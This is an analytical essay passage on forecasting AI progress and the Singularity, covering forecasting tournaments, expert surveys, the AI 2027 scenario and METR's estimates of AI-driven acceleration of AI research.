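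The choice of participants probably mattered too. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. Other experts might have produced a different median, though this doesn't make either group wrong.

The wording of the question can matter even more. In a survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds such as "1 in 1,000". The estimates given as odds were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and would probably be less affected, but nobody had tested this. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tournament as evidence that such estimates are unreliable, and the survey result strongly supports their view.

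### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned the progress of AI on three sets of test questions and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

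| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Shafer's betting method gives a rough measure of how strongly the results count against the superforecasters. A critic who bet against them at each step, using the experts' probabilities as his own, would have turned £1 into about £65. But this calculation treats the four results as separate surprises. They are closer to a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, and someone who saw the first result would have raised her other forecasts.

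The two groups were also almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for instance, and expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

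The institute had hoped to use these results to decide whose estimates of long-run risk to trust, but it found no connection between accuracy and those estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants were as worried about extinction as the least accurate quarter, and the correlations for the individual risks were all close to zero.

This result isn't very informative yet. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on who ends up in the top quarter, and few of the questions had much to do with extinction. More answers will come in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does say so, the experts will have given the event nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have only a slight advantage, with 99% against 91%.

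### Does the skill carry over to a Singularity?

Some habits of good political forecasters should help with any question. They start from base rates, revise their estimates when the news changes, and keep their numbers consistent with one another. Consistency over time matters especially for long forecasts. Someone who sees a constant 10% chance of an event in each five-year period should give it 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters who began at 10% or more raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. The proliferation specialists came closest to the correct figures.

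The same arithmetic shows why a good record on one-year questions is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of a Singularity. At a constant yearly chance, 20% by 2100 is about 0.3% a year, and 2% by 2100 is about 0.03%. The average superforecaster could divide probabilities into about eleven useful categories, and both of these yearly figures fall into the lowest. Her results in the Good Judgment Project therefore don't show whether she can tell them apart. Testing that would take hundreds or thousands of questions about very unlikely events, as the calculations about rare risks showed.

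Forecasters may also learn a habit from political questions that is wrong for forecasting the singularity. Most dramatic things that could happen in the next few months don't, so a forecaster usually scores better by predicting that things will stay as they are. The superforecasters' low forecasts for AI progress look like an example of this habit, although four questions are too few to prove it.

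Specialists don't always forecast better. They had an advantage on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and in the 2022 tournament the experts did better on the AI tests but not overall. If I had to choose between the groups on AI alone, I would choose the experts, based on the four tests.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the tournament's long-range numbers read more like opinion polls than forecasts. That is fair for now, but unlike a poll, the tournament will go on producing results in 2030 and 2050. If the people who do well on AI questions in those years also agree about the rest of the century, we will have a better reason to listen to them. At present, a superforecaster's 5% estimate for the Singularity deserves attention mainly for the reasons she gives.

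### Forecasts by machine

By mid-2026, AI systems had become nearly as good as the best human forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a summer 2024 test, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.122, compared with 0.096 for the superforecasters' combined forecast (lower is better). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system came third behind two humans in a recent seasonal contest on Metaculus, a result Scott Alexander considers a statistical tie.

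Machine forecasts are also cheap. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast of whether colds would become half as common in America by 2040. The system took five minutes and gave a probability of 7%. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring about the reasoning, but all three could be wrong for the same reason. Alexander didn't trust the systems when they put the chance of a treaty between America and China to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%, because he thought the question was too unlike those they had been shown to forecast well.

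AI systems could make the thousands of short-term forecasts needed to test small probabilities, but their forecasts about 2100 still couldn't be scored until then. One way around the wait would be to train a system only on texts written before 1990, ask it about 2020, and score its answers immediately. The system would have to know nothing about later events, and Lee and colleagues describe how early studies went wrong because the models had already seen the answers. Even if this problem were avoided, the test would cover only the kinds of change that happened between 1990 and 2020, which didn't include a Singularity.

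## The record of dated forecasts about AI

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but people have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and some of their dates have passed. The table shows how a few well-known forecasts stood in late November 2026.

| Forecaster | What would happen | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine ("more probable than not") | By 2000 | Didn't happen |
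| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Walsh, 2016 | Superhuman AI | 2046 to 2056 | Open |

Vinge named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising such machines within thirty years. The deadline for a promise like that moves back each time someone repeats it. But Vinge gave no probability, saying only that he would be surprised to be wrong, and people may not agree in 2030 about whether he was wrong. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he said that if the transition took years, even its beginning and end might be "a matter of debate".

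Kurzweil's 2029 date is firmer than his 2045 date because he bet money on it. In 2002 he wagered with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, and they agreed on detailed rules for the test. His 2045 date has no such rules. *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article, describes him as expecting the world's computers to overtake human brains in computing power at about the time that superhuman AI appears. Engineers could confirm the increase in computing power while people still disagreed about whether superhuman AI had appeared.

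### Ninety-five old predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) examined 95 predictions of when people would create AI. The experts contradicted one another, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The data therefore don't show that experts lack special knowledge of the subject. But the mistake doesn't affect the contradictions between experts, so at least some of their predictions must be wrong.

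Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which the writer Kevin Kelly proposed. It holds that people who look forward to a technology tend to predict that it will arrive just in time for them to see it. If every forecaster did this, a 30-year-old would put AI about fifty years away and a 60-year-old about twenty, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation close to −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the actual correlation as −0.017, which is practically zero. (An early post about the database, *ai timeline predictions are we getting better*, had to guess the forecasters' ages because nobody had recorded them.)

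That is good evidence against the strict version of the law, but a looser version could still be true. If everyone says "twenty years", nearly everyone under sixty is predicting something they can expect to see, yet the predictions have no correlation with age. So deBoer may be right that people flatter themselves about the importance of their own times, even though older people don't predict earlier dates than younger people do.

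### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers four times since 2016 when they expect advances in AI to happen. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions hardly changed between the first three surveys, which makes the answers easier to compare. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The group also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table gives the years by which the researchers, taken together, thought each had a 50% chance of happening.

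| When they answered | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey. AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, and the Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes its method. The organisers used 19,874 email addresses to invite researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, a long time in this field.

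The table's last column is odd. An occupation is a set of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. For any given year, the researchers should therefore think it at least as likely that machines can do every occupation as that they can do every task. Yet their forecast for every occupation is 56 years later than their forecast for every task. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions are about what machines could do, not whether people will be using them.

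Someone who held both opinions would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In 2023 the researchers gave "every occupation" a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so suppose a woman gives it 20% by 2047 and gives "every task" 50% by the same year. She will pay £50 for a ticket that pays £100 if machines can do every task by 2047, and she will sell for £20 a ticket that pays £100 if they can do every occupation by then. If machines can do every task, the two £100 payments cancel and she loses £30. She also loses £30 if they can do neither, and £130 if they can do every occupation but somehow not every task.

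The 2023 survey put the two questions to different researchers, chosen at random, so it may be that no individual gave both answers. But if all of them would have answered both questions coherently, two large random groups would have given coherent answers too. Many of the researchers must therefore hold opinions that shift with the wording. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" sounds abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as a surgeon's or their own.

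Between 2016 and 2024, the date for "every task" moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042, but changing the question moves it by 56 years. This makes 2042 hard to take at face value. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the selection effect that Narayanan and Kapoor suspected. The trend towards earlier dates is better evidence than any one date, because each survey used much the same wording.

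### Medians with conditions attached

Other forecasters have given dates for AGI, but they mean different things by the term. The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's dates in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions as of 26 July 2026.

| Forecast | Median date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
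| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | One system passes a Turing test and a school mathematics exam, resolves ambiguous sentences, and learns an old video game |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | One system passes a harder Turing test and exams in many subjects, writes programs, and assembles a model car |
| Institute's superforecasters | 2047 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation |
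| Institute's experts | 2050 | The same |

The institute's dates assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median chance of that was 80%, so the experts' date of 2050 means roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), whereas the survey's date of 2042 means a 50% chance by 2042. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, but the second question requires a robot, so slow progress in robotics could account for much of the difference.

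Medians also hide how far experts disagree. In a 2025 survey of the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. That question may be settled early. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the prize problems. If mathematicians accept the proof, the 81% forecasts would get Brier scores of about 0.04 and the 30% forecasts 0.49. But someone who said 30% might object that a human took part.

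### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that it "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small games that people can solve without instructions. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for Astra, 99.9% and 62.7%. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. The higher score used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models, and it said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

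The newspaper *Expansión* covered the argument that month under a headline that translates as "AGI has arrived", a claim the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% said nobody could ever build it. The sample is small, so the true share who think AGI exists could easily be 15% or 30%.

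Suppose someone said in 2020 that there was a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2026. Her Brier score is 0.49 if AGI has arrived and 0.09 if it hasn't, and researchers looking at the same machines would disagree about which score applies. Even a precise-sounding forecast, such as "at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026", is true on one harness and false on another. A forecaster has to specify the event, who will judge whether it happened, and how they will judge it.

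### How "AI 2027" did

Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems come to do AI research by the end of 2027. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction, the group compared the actual change with the predicted change, and it found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. The group also thought most of the predictions without numbers were on track.

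The scenario's superhuman coder appears in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would take about 35 months and appear around March 2028. But the scenario expects AI to speed up its own development, so a small early lag could lead to a much longer delay later, or to almost none if the acceleration comes anyway.

Publishing the grades was good practice, though people who mark their own work have some freedom in deciding what "on track" means. A good grade for 2025 is also weak evidence for the 2027 predictions, because most sceptics expected many of the same things in 2025, and the predictions that separate the two groups come at the end of the story. Suppose the believers gave each of ten early predictions an 80% chance, the sceptics gave each 70%, and eight came true. If the predictions were independent, that result is only 1.3 times as likely on the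 believers' view as on the sceptics'.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also kept revising their dates. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The forecast was based on time horizons, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months. He also cut the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement he made because a new model had impressed him, without a measurement of what such a coder needs. At a steady doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, *Q2.5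 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admitted that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows which horizon is long enough.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. New evidence from Anthropic changed their minds. By their reckoning, it put AI's contribution to AI research five months ahead of the original scenario. Mowshowitz also takes the evidence seriously, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the same milestone at under 50% for 2027. He also complains that people who argue about timelines are often dating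 different events.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast has a deadline and a fairly clear event, so it is much easier to test than most forecasts in this field. It is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is reasonable, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for one. But if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, people will argue about whether any slowdown was substantial. They could prevent much of that argument by saying now how long a pause would have to last, and at how many companies, to count as substantial.

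### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an intelligence explosion as AI "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Anthropic has set an earlier warning threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning a sustained doubling of the usual pace. In the system card, or safety document, for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic did not find that the model had reached this threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card did give an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

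METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between mid-August and late October, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025. The first four rows of the table are METR's estimates, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises them.

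| What the estimate covers | Speed, where 1 is the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
| The part due to AI, if that is 80% of the increase | About 1.7 |

The last row matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns progress "attributable to AI". METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI has added about 0.7, and a pace of 1.7 falls short of a doubling. Yet Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had done so by July. *Handoff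 at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American regulators in November that it may cross the threshold soon. Anthropic set its threshold before it had the evidence, as Popper would have wished, but a threshold of 2 is hard to apply when the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate also depends on the index. Gaining twice as many points a year means twice the progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. Walsh's problem with measuring intelligence applies here too, and it affects the claim that progress is "twice as fast" more than the claim that models are improving.

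Anthropic's staff report a far larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may be exaggerating, but both figures could be right if AI helps with only part of the work. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole job goes 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the whole job would go only 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 times as fast. A twofold speed-up could therefore be close to the limit or the start of a much larger one, depending on whether AI can take over the remaining 45%.

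METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and says that publishing the details would help others go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy if the danger is real, but it also means that almost nobody can examine the best evidence for an approaching intelligence explosion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR needs Anthropic's permission to do such work.

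Still, the result surprised people who had made forecasts, which makes it more valuable. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is roughly right, his forecast was too low. Hickman argued that evidence can change people's opinions about advanced AI, and in November it changed several people's opinions within a week.

OpenAI uses other measures. *2027*, a newsletter post by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement on 17 November. In the 2025 version of its rules, "High" meant roughly that the model helped as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. The next level, "Critical", requires either a superhuman research agent or the development of a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several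 months. Pistillo and colleagues object that each company reports by its own metrics. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, while OpenAI says its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human effort, and nobody can convert one figure into the other.

### What would count against it

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, compares the benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the tasks AI can complete in practice are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. At OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* had projected.

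Naam and METR could both be right, since METR's estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, while Naam uses little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has released less. But the disagreement should narrow over time, because if AI is about to take over research, it also has to get better at messy tasks.

These results would lower the probability of an approaching intelligence explosion:

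| Result | Who could measure it |
|---|---|
| Capability scores go back to rising at their old pace, although companies use more and more AI in research | Epoch AI for public models; METR and the companies for internal ones |
| The speed-up stays near 2 through 2027 instead of growing | METR and Anthropic |
| The gap between benchmark tasks and real research tasks keeps widening | OpenAI and Google |
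| Companies still need human researchers at the end of 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | The companies |

The second is the most informative. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, ten years of progress would take five, which would change a great deal but wouldn't compress years into months. If the pace kept doubling every year, it would go from 2 to 16 in three years, and AI developers would make sixteen years of the old progress in one. A single estimate of about 2 is consistent with both cases, just as the early steps of a process that fades out look like those of one that doesn't. A second assessment in late 2027, using the same index and starting period, would be much better evidence than the first.

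These results would count heavily against a Singularity that begins in 2027 or 2028, but only slightly against a forecast of one in the 2070s, and they would not refute a Singularity by 2100. If AI does take over AI research in 2027, Good's version of the Singularity will look much more likely, but economists will still have to wait to see whether world output doubles within a year.
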